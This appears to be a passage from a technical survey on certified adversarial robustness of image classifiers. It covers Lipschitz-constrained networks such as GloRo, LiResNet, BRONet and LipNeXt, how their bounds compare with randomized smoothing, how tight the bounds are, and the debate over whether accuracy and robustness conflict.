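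$L$ is difficult to find. For several CIFAR-10 networks, Delattre and colleagues list the product bound and a gradient-ascent estimate of the steepest slope near the test images.

| Network | Noise in training | Estimated local constant | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 132 billion |
| LiResNet | none | 22 | 37 |
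| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

Training with noise made both networks much flatter near the images. This may help explain why smoothed classifiers withstand larger attacks than their certificates guarantee, since the standard formula has to allow for a jump that these networks don't have. But a search for the steepest slope can only underestimate it, which is why CLEVER wasn't a certificate. The product bound is a valid upper limit, but for ResNet-110 it is so large that the ramp it allows is almost a jump. The proven bound is useful only for LiResNet, whose architecture keeps the constant small. With $L=6$ and $\sigma=0.12$, the slope limit at an even split is 7.7, compared with 8.3 from the standard theorem.

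In their experiment on LiResNet, Delattre and colleagues used estimated constants and got an accuracy curve closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard certified curve was. They present this as an explanation of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, not as a guarantee. Part of the gap may also come from their ordinary 40-step gradient-based attack, which they acknowledge probably overstates the network's robustness because it did not target the smoothed classifier directly. Salman and colleagues had already found on CIFAR-10 that the strength of an attack on the smoothed classifier depends on how many noisy copies it uses per step. With one copy, their attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base network, but it became stronger with each increase up to about 128 copies, which moved the accuracy under attack closer to the certified accuracy.

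## From 2021: Training for large margins, up to ImageNet

A known Lipschitz constant $L$ certifies an ℓ2 radius $\varepsilon$ only where the margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$, so training must also produce large margins. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a series of CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different fixed Lipschitz constant.

| Lipschitz constant | Margin needed at radius 36/255 | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy at 36/255 |
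|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 3.2 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 6.4 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 25.6 | 88.6% | 0.8% |

The last network is the most accurate and has almost no certificates. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is already down to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so raising the margin to 25.6 barely reduces the loss. But AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, still left 33% of the test images correctly classified at a distance of 0.5, so the shortage of certificates is partly due to a loose bound.

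Dividing this network's scores by 128 would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing its labels, so a 1-Lipschitz network can reach 88.6% accuracy on these images. The network in the first row stopped at 63% because of its loss function. When margins cannot grow large, even easy images keep a noticeable loss, so training keeps enlarging their margins at the expense of the harder images.

### Lipschitz-margin training

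An obvious remedy is to build the required margin into the loss. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) adds $\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$ to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius to be certified. With scores of 7, 5 and 1, the correct class first, and $L=10$, the certified radius is 0.14. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the scores become 7, 6.41 and 2.41, and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.13 to 0.45. For $\varepsilon=0.2$ the second score rises to 7.83, above the first, so the loss is computed as if the image were misclassified.

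They use the product bound for $L$ and recompute it at every training step. Because the bound is a differentiable function of the weights, training can lower the loss either by enlarging the margins or by reducing $L$. As in spectral normalization, a single power-method step is enough each time, and it takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. If the required radius is too large, the network that minimizes the loss gives every image the same scores.

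The bound also includes batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel by a learned factor. Parseval networks and spectral-norm penalties do not account for this factor, so it can undo their limits on the weights.

On a small network for 28 × 28 images, the training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the ordinary network's median attack radius of 0.97. Attack radii on the network trained this way were typically 1.72 times the certified radii, whereas the ordinary network's median attack radius was about 80 times its median certified radius.

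Larger networks were harder to certify. For a 16-layer residual network that classifies photographs of house numbers, the median certified radius was about 0.029. Tsuzuku and colleagues raised it above 0.08 by replacing some layers and training for a radius of 0.1, but accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

### GloRo: a class for "not certified"

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made the certificate part of the network's output. Their GloRo networks have one extra class, written ⊥. If $c$ is the class with the highest ordinary score and $L_{cj}$ bounds the cross-Lipschitz constant, the score of the extra class is

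$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{j\neq c}\big\{f_j(x)+L_{cj}\,\varepsilon\big\}.$$

If $f_c(x)$ is higher than the score of ⊥, then $f_c(x)-f_j(x)>L_{cj}\,\varepsilon$ for every rival $j$, which is the condition for certifying a radius of $\varepsilon$. If ⊥ has the highest score, the condition fails for at least one rival, and the network abstains. For example, suppose the top two scores are 7 and 5 and $L_{cj}=10$ for every rival. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ⊥ scores 6 and the network certifies its prediction. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, ⊥ scores 7.5 and the network abstains.

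Because ⊥ is never the correct answer, ordinary cross-entropy over the enlarged set of classes penalizes a correct but uncertified label as well as a wrong one. Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss that combines cross-entropy on the ordinary scores with a penalty on the difference between the predicted probabilities with and without the extra class.

GloRo uses one global Lipschitz constant for all inputs, which Hein and Andriushchenko had judged too coarse for deep networks. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of inputs at radius $\varepsilon$, some other classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them at the same radius with a global constant.

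The proof for two classes builds that classifier. Inputs in the set with different labels must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would have both labels. Now give every point in space the label of the nearest input in the set, and let its lead be its distance to the nearest place where the label changes. This lead has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Take an input $a$ from the set and any boundary point $p$. Some input $b$ with the other label is at least as close to $p$ as $a$ is, so

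$$2\|p-a\| \ \ge\ \|p-a\|+\|p-b\| \ \ge\ \|a-b\| \ >\ 2\varepsilon .$$

Every input in the set is therefore more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, and the global constant certifies this. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a function, and that the product bound may be loose even if it does.

The bound was fairly tight in practice. For a GloRo network trained on CIFAR-10, the product bound was 15.8 and the true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high. The network certified 58.4% of the test images at a radius of 36/255, about 7 percentage points more than the best earlier deterministic method. Part of the gain came from MaxMin activations, which worked much better than ReLU. The published code had flaws that could produce false certificates (see the section on floating-point arithmetic).

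### Offset and temperature

With their AOL layers, Prach and Lampert introduced a loss with two settings, an offset $m$ and a temperature $t$. Brau and colleagues give the general formula. For two classes and a margin $M$ in favour of the correct one, it reduces to

$$t\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(m-M)/t}\big).$$

The offset lowers the correct class's score, which is equivalent to raising all the others, and is typically set to $\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$. The temperature determines how quickly the loss shrinks once the margin exceeds the offset. The loss falls at a rate of $1/(1+e^{(M-m)/t})$ per unit of margin. For an offset of $m=0.2$ and a margin of $M=0.5$, this rate is 0.05 at $t=0.1$ and 0.43 at $t=1$, so the image has little effect on training at the low temperature, but training continues to enlarge its margin at the high one.

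Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower ordinary accuracy. The AOL network's results fit this pattern. According to Hu and colleagues, it is only 71.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 but has a certified robust accuracy of 49.0% at 108/255. A LipNeXt network from 2026 is 85.0% accurate and has a certified robust accuracy of 43.3% at that radius.

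Dividing the scores by the temperature $t$ has the same effect on cross-entropy as dividing the Lipschitz constant by $t$, so the networks with constants from 1 to 128 also show the effect of lowering the temperature. LiST, a method by Chiron and colleagues, chooses the constant automatically. It sets aside a tenth of the training images. After each pass through the rest, it finds the $T$ for which dividing the scores by $T$ makes the predicted probabilities best fit the held-out labels, and then divides the constant $L$ by $T$. An overconfident network has $T$ above 1 and so gets a smaller constant in the next pass.

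On CIFAR-10, the constant settled near 35 whether it started at 0.01 or at 10. The resulting network had 86.6% accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy at 36/255. With an offset of 3, accuracy fell to 76.9% and certified accuracy rose to 63.1%. A network with the constant fixed at 4 did about as well, so the benefit of LiST is more reliable probabilities and less tuning, not larger certificates.

The EMMA loss, from 2023, changes the offset instead. With scores of 7, 5 and 1, a uniform offset raises the second and third classes by the same amount, even though the third is already three times as far behind the first as the second is. EMMA adapts the offsets to the runner-up at each image to require a large radius against the closest class.

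### LiResNet and BRONet

In 2023 Kai Hu, Andy Zou and colleagues, who introduced EMMA, brought deterministic certificates to ImageNet with a residual network called LiResNet. During training, they estimated each block's Lipschitz constant with the power method, rather than fixing it in advance, and added a penalty on the product of these constants to the loss. With 51 million parameters, LiResNet certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255. In 2024 four of the same researchers published a recipe that added artificial training images and an orthogonal layer based on the Cholesky decomposition, and an enlarged LiResNet reached 38.3%.

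BRONet, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds its orthogonal layers from reflections. For a free matrix $V$ with fewer columns than rows, the layer's matrix is

$$Q=I-2P,\qquad P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

$P$ projects onto the directions spanned by the columns of $V$, so $Q$ reverses those directions and leaves the perpendicular ones unchanged. Since $P^\top=P$ and $P^2=P$, we get $Q^\top Q=I-4P+4P=I$, and $Q$ is orthogonal. If $V$ is the single column (1, 1), then

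$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) where it is. With as many independent columns as rows, $P$ would be the identity and $Q$ could only flip every sign.

The formula is exact and needs no iteration, unlike the Björck steps in BCOP. For convolutions, BRONet applies it separately at each frequency, as Cayley layers do. This requires complex numbers, which Hu and colleagues say prevent BRONet from using the fast low-precision arithmetic of modern processors.

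BRONet also has its own loss, logit annealing, which gives less weight to images whose margin is already well above the target, so training concentrates on the others. BRONet certified 37.6% of ImageNet at 36/255 without artificial images and 40.7% with them.

### LipNeXt: keeping the weights orthogonal

Instead of converting an unconstrained matrix at every training step, Hu and colleagues start each layer of LipNeXt (2026) with an orthogonal matrix $X$ and only ever multiply it by other orthogonal matrices. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $X$, and $\eta$ is the step size, the simplest version of the update is

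$$X\ \leftarrow\ X\exp\!\big(-\eta\,\tfrac12(X^\top G-G^\top X)\big).$$

The matrix in the exponent is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, as in the SOC layer.

Suppose $X$ is the 2 × 2 identity, $G$ has a 1 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, and $\eta=0.1$. A step of ordinary gradient descent gives the matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0, 1), which stretches some vectors by 5%. The formula above instead gives a rotation by 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, which preserves the length of every vector.

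Computing a matrix exponential exactly takes too long for large matrices. But large networks train with small steps, around 0.001, so the exponent $A$ is small and the first few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt uses $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$ when the norm of $A$ is below 0.05, more terms up to a norm of 1, and the full exponential above that. For a skew-symmetric $A$,

$$\big(I+A+\tfrac12A^2\big)^\top\big(I+A+\tfrac12A^2\big)=I+\tfrac14A^4,$$

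so the short version changes squared lengths by less than two parts in a million. The error never shortens a vector, however, so it can build up over thousands of steps. Hu and colleagues therefore replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data.

They also adapt Lookahead, a method that steadies training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (the average of $I$ and $-I$ is zero), so they add up the exponents from the last few steps, return to the earlier matrix and apply half the total. On CIFAR-10, omitting either this version of Lookahead or the regular correction lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 by just under one percentage point.

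### Shifts in place of convolutions

These updates do not work for convolution filters, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead. At each position in the image, it multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix $R$. It then moves one sixteenth of the channels one pixel left, another sixteenth right, another up and another down. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, and the other three quarters of the channels stay in place. Shifting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. Finally, the block multiplies by $R^\top$ and by another orthogonal matrix $M$, adds a constant and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

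Without the shift, $R^\top R$ would cancel and no information would pass between neighbouring pixels. When Hu and colleagues removed the shift, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, possibly because the network then loses information about position. Each block also adds a learned value for every position to help keep that information.

Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves the length of every image only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1. The theorem fails for some small images. On a 3 × 3 image, a filter with −7/9 in one position and 2/9 in the other eight also preserves length, because it is a reflection of the kind BRONet uses. But the theorem does hold for a $k\times k$ filter on an image at least $2k-1$ pixels wide and high, so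 for a 3 × 3 filter the image must be at least 5 × 5. If such a filter had two or more nonzero entries, one could slide a copy of it until exactly one nonzero entry of each overlapped. Preserving length would require the product of these two entries to be zero, which is impossible.

### Scaling to two billion parameters

Each block has two square matrices, so 32 blocks with 4,096 channels have $2\times32\times4096^2$ weights, about 1.07 billion. Widening the network to 5,792 channels doubles the number of weights. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the smaller network and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

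Hu and colleagues studied the effect of network size using 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. With 32 blocks, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%. Depth helped less. At 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 blocks gave only 26.8%.

The next table compares the methods. The figures come from Hu and colleagues, who report or quote them, except those for GloRo and LiST. "Artificial images" means that training included images generated by a diffusion model.

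| Method | Year | Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Parameters | Artificial images | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | – | no | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| BRONet | 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
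| LiST, offset 3 | 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | – | no | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| BRONet | 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LiResNet | 2023 | ImageNet | 36/255 | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ | 2024 | ImageNet | 36/255 | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 2025 | ImageNet | 36/255 | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
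| BRONet | 2025 | ImageNet | 36/255 | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | ImageNet | 36/255 | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 2023 | ImageNet | 1 | 51 million | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | ImageNet | 1 | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A change of length 1 can take one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each ImageNet radius, and the model for radius 1 is 16 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

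LipNeXt's reported lead on ImageNet is 8 percentage points at radius 1 and 3 at radius 36/255. Both figures depend on which model it is compared with. At 36/255, BRONet trained with artificial images is only half a point behind with about one twentieth of the parameters, although LipNeXt might also improve with such images. At radius 1, the only comparison is with LiResNet from 2023, which is about forty times smaller. Increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255.

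### What artificial images add

Without extra training data, enlarging LipNeXt beyond a certain size still raised its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. With artificial images added, the 512-million-parameter version had the highest certified accuracy.

The extra images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they matter more than the choice of layer. Networks built from seven kinds of layer, including Cayley, LOT, SOC, SLL and BRONet's reflections, were all trained with artificial images, and their certified accuracies at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

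Brau and colleagues say that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to 8% in some cases, citing Altstidl and colleagues' 2024 study of generated data and the 2024 recipe. They also cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. If that means percentage points and the trend continues, gaining 20 points takes 16 times as many images and gaining 40 takes 256 times as many. Brau and colleagues doubt that the trend can continue indefinitely.

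### Compared with randomized smoothing

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with smoothing on computation and the kind of guarantee, but not on accuracy. Smoothing is far more accurate on ImageNet. In 2019 Salman and colleagues used it to certify 38% of images at a radius of 1.5. Those certificates also cover a radius of 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used smoothing to certify 71% at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at the much smaller radius of 36/255. Smoothing is so slow that researchers usually test it on at most 1,000 images, but this adds only a few percentage points of uncertainty.

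Results on smaller images are mixed. When Leino and colleagues ran the 2019 smoothing method themselves, it certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 58.4% for GloRo. But GloRo did better on Tiny ImageNet at the same radius (22.4% to 16.9%) and on MNIST at a radius of 1.58 (62.8% to 59.1%). LipNeXt's 73.2% on CIFAR-10 is well above the smoothing figure, but smoothing has also improved since 2019.

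Certification takes far less computation with Lipschitz networks than with randomized smoothing. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set with GloRo in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took more than ten hours. LipNeXt also needs only one run per image, although each run involves up to two billion parameters. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, which would still be much slower than Lipschitz networks. It is faster because it replaces the network with a linear approximation around each input, and its published accuracies are for ℓ1 changes.

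LipNeXt's certificate is also deterministic, whereas a smoothing certificate typically has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. Hu and colleagues consider even this too high where security is critical, and say that lowering it would take far more noisy copies. With unanimous votes, however, the number of copies needed for a given radius is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted failure probability, so reducing that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number, from about 5,100 to 10,200 for a radius of $3\sigma$.

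## 2018 to 2026: How tight the bounds are, and where they become vacuous

Four kinds of slack can make a certified radius smaller than an attack radius. Take two classes, and let $m$ be the winner's lead at the input, $d$ the minimal perturbation and $a$ the attack radius. Let $L$ be the true global Lipschitz constant of the lead, $L_d$ its local constant within distance $d$ of the input, and $K$ the upper bound that the certificate uses. The certified radius is $m/K$, so the tightness ratio is

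$$\frac{m/K}{a}\;=\;\frac{L}{K}\cdot\frac{L_d}{L}\cdot\frac{m/d}{L_d}\cdot\frac{d}{a}.$$

No factor can exceed 1. For example, the lead falls from $m$ to zero over a distance $d$ at an average rate of $m/d$, which cannot exceed $L_d$, the steepest slope in the ball.

| Factor | Why it falls below 1 | Can training raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| $L/K$ | The layers' worst cases do not line up, so the product of their norms is too large | Yes |
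| $L_d/L$ | The network is steeper somewhere else than near this input | Yes |
| $(m/d)/L_d$ | The score grows more slowly than the distance to the boundary | Yes, in principle |
| $d/a$ | The attack misses the nearest flip | No, this takes a better search |

Some of these factors have been measured. $L/K$ was at least 0.70 for the GloRo network on CIFAR-10, but below 0.001 for Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network with two inputs. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues, $d/a$ averaged about 0.9. The two middle factors are harder to measure because they depend on the exact minimal perturbation.

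An example from *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) shows that scores giving the same labels can have very different certified radii. Two training points, 0 and 1, belong to different classes, and the classifier switches label halfway between them, so both points are 0.5 from the boundary. If the score jumps at the boundary, it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the certified radius is zero. If the score instead falls linearly from 1 to −1 between 0.45 and 0.55, its Lipschitz constant is 20 and the certified radius is 0.05. The score $1-2x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a certified radius of 0.5, which equals the true distance to the boundary.

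A tighter bound cannot help a network that really is fragile. Brau and colleagues plot a ResNet-56 whose margin at one CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate there can exceed that distance. At the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24. Its margin must therefore be about $0.24\times\sqrt2\approx0.34$, about a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

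### What training can remove

When the network is fixed, a loose certifier leaves some robust inputs uncertified. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that training can avoid this, because it only has to find one accurate and robust function on which the certifier's simple bound is tight. They acknowledge that training for a loose certificate can constrain the network too much and reduce its accuracy and its true robustness.

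Orthogonal layers raise $L/K$ directly. Residual blocks are harder to bound tightly because the usual bound for $x+g(x)$, 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of $g$, can be loose. If $g(x)=-0.5x$, the bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5, and over ten such blocks the bound becomes $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times the true constant. LiResNet avoids this by making $g$ linear, so the whole block is a single matrix with a computable norm. Mangal and colleagues note that linear branches are less expressive than nonlinear ones.

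To raise $L_d/L$, training has to flatten the network where it is steepest, even if no data lie there. Penalizing the global constant does this, but can also make the network flatter than necessary near the data. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), which trains with such a penalty, lists its use of global constants as a limitation.

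Certifying a network after ordinary or adversarial training is much harder. Mangal and colleagues knew of no certification method with nontrivial ℓ2 results on adversarially trained networks of the size used in VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers. Even for ℓ∞ changes, the best verifiers could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of the images on a small ResNet.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared two small fully connected networks, both about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10. The Lipschitz bound was 15.2 for the network with constrained weights and 7,618.8 for the other. Both bounds use the root-mean-square norm, which is a vector's length divided by the square root of its number of entries. With 3,072 colour values as input and ten scores as output, the corresponding ℓ2 bounds are about 0.87 and 435. At equal margins,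 the constrained network's certified radius would be about 500 times larger. That network also kept more of its accuracy under attack as the permitted change grew, so the constraint reduced its actual sensitivity as well as the slack in the bound. But it gave the correct class a lower average probability on unaltered images, which suggests that its margins were smaller and that the real gain in radius is less than 500-fold.

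### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, so Prach and Lampert call it an "efficient, yet conservative, proxy" in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024).

A loose bound can leave a large gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For Chiron and colleagues' network with a constant of 128, the gap was at least 32 percentage points at 36/255.

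For recent 1-Lipschitz networks, accuracy on unaltered images already limits the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, since an attack cannot increase the number of correctly classified images. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images minus certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, using Hu and colleagues' figures for networks trained without artificial images. Each entry is the largest share of test images, in percentage points, that could be robust without a certificate.

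| Network | At 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 7.6 | 15.2 | 22.6 |
| BRONet | 11.0 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 11.8 | 26.2 | 41.7 |

At the smallest radius, a perfect certifier could raise LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 73.2% by at most 11.8 points, and any larger improvement would require a better network. At 108/255, the limit is too high to show whether the certificates are loose or changes within that radius can flip the decisions, and only a strong attack could lower it. AOL has the smallest gaps partly because it is the least accurate of the three on unaltered images.

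### Signed-distance classifiers

A certificate is exact if the absolute value of the score equals the distance to the boundary. Suppose a two-class classifier has a single score $F$, positive for one class and negative for the other. If $F$ is 1-Lipschitz, the boundary is at least $|F(x)|$ away from $x$, so $|F(x)|$ is a certified radius. Suppose also that the gradient of $F$ has length 1 everywhere along the path that follows it from $x$ towards a score of zero. The score then changes by exactly 1 per unit of distance, so the path reaches the boundary after a length of $|F(x)|$, and the certified radius equals the minimal perturbation.

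Researchers call such models signed-distance classifiers. Brau and colleagues cite two designs from 2023, one of them a network whose gradient has length 1 by construction. They state the condition for a smooth $F$, and smoothness matters. Suppose a classifier accepts a point if both its coordinates are positive. The score

$$F(x)=\min(x_1,x_2),$$

which a single MaxMin unit can compute, is 1-Lipschitz and has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except on the diagonal. At (2, 1) its certificate of 1 is exact. At (−1, −1) the certificate is also 1, but the nearest boundary point is the corner, √2 ≈ 1.41 away. The path to the corner runs along the kink in $F$, where the score rises by only 0.71 per unit.

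Adding a third term makes the certificate exact at (−1, −1). The score $\min\big(x_1,\,x_2,\,(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2\big)$ gives the same labels, and its certificate at that point is √2. At other points where both coordinates are negative, the certificate is at least 92% of the true distance, compared with 71% before. With five evenly spaced directions instead of three, it is at least 98%. But the true distance in this region is $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, a curved function that no finite number of flat pieces can match everywhere.

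This helps explain a 2023 result by Leino, which Mangal and colleagues describe. If inputs of different classes are always at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, some function classifies them robustly and has an exact Lipschitz certificate everywhere. But approximating this function with a piecewise linear network takes more capacity than representing a robust boundary alone. In the example above, two lines are enough for the boundary, and the extra pieces only improve the certificate.

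### The limit of plain ReLU networks

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, asked whether Lipschitz certificates are inherently limited. They first showed that if images of different classes are more than $c$ apart, a function with a Lipschitz constant of $2/c$ can certify every image in the dataset at a radius of $c/2$. The function has a cone-shaped bump at each image, positive for one class and negative for the other, whose magnitude falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of $c/2$.

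In MNIST, 95% of images are at least 4.06 away in ℓ2 from the nearest image of another class. The corresponding distance for CIFAR-10 is 4.58, which would allow a certified radius of half that, 2.29, or about 16 times the usual benchmark radius of 36/255. Huster and colleagues expected the bump function to generalize poorly, and it does give a score of zero to any new image that is not close to one it has stored.

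The negative result concerns ReLU networks whose certificate uses the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms (the product bound). Huster and colleagues considered the score's slope along a straight line through the input space, scaled so that each unit is a change of ℓ∞ size 1. They proved that the sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most twice the product bound. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, which gives a total of 4. The product bound must therefore be at least 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

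More turns make the bound looser. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns has a total of $9\times2+2=20$, so any ReLU network that computes it, whatever its width or depth, has a product bound of at least 10. Its certificates are at most a tenth of what its true Lipschitz constant would allow.

Huster and colleagues extended the limit to ℓ2 by arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is false for the column (1, 1), which has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. Anil and colleagues later proved a different limit for ReLU networks that holds in ℓ2.

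Bounding two layers together removes part of the slack. With all the on-off settings of the ReLUs considered jointly, the bound for $|x|$ is exactly 1. But for

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$$

the joint bound is 2, because it allows both ReLUs to be on at once. One is on only above 1 and the other only below −1, so the true constant is again 1.

Huster and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalized its product bound. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, then stopped helping and lowered accuracy. The same pattern appeared on the training images, so they attributed it to the networks' limited expressiveness rather than overfitting. They called for "universal Lipschitz networks" that could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound.

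GroupSort provided such a family within months, at least for ℓ∞ and single-output functions, and residual ReLU layers later provided one for ℓ2. The limit therefore applies to plain ReLU layers with a product bound, not to Lipschitz certificates in general.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Another claimed limit would apply to every classifier, with or without certificates. Tsipras and colleagues constructed data for which high accuracy rules out robustness. One input coordinate equals the label except for occasional flips. Each of the others is weakly related to the label, with a Gaussian distribution whose mean is $r$ for one class and $-r$ for the other. A classifier that uses only the reliable coordinate is wrong whenever that coordinate is flipped. A more accurate classifier has to combine the weak coordinates, but an attacker who can change every coordinate by $2r$ can give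 them the distribution of the other class.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that image data differ from the constructed data, in which two inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in four datasets. The table omits a few duplicate and very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

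| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

A classifier can label all of these images correctly and robustly as long as the attack size is below half the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues prove this with a function that measures the distance to each class, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

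The measurements do not fully support the conclusion. In high dimensions, a finite sample can be well separated even if the underlying classes overlap, because the images are all far from one another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not prove perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, although test images were also far from training images of other classes. The separation shows that these particular images can be classified robustly, but not that a network can learn to do so from them.

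Their training experiments suggest that learning is the bottleneck. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for attacks of size 0.031. The slope is the largest ratio of output change (in ℓ1) to input change (in ℓ∞) that a search found near each test image, averaged over the images. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's output near each training image.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Slope found |
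|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest penalty | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

The gradient penalty and adversarial training produced similar slopes, but accuracy under attack was twice as high with adversarial training. A low slope alone is not enough for high accuracy under attack, as the certificate formula predicts, because the margin also matters.

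The adversarially trained network was 93.5% accurate under attack on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout to TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, TRADES slightly improved the ordinary accuracy of the larger of two networks and raised its accuracy under attack from 86.0% to 98.7%. These numbers come from a ten-step attack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

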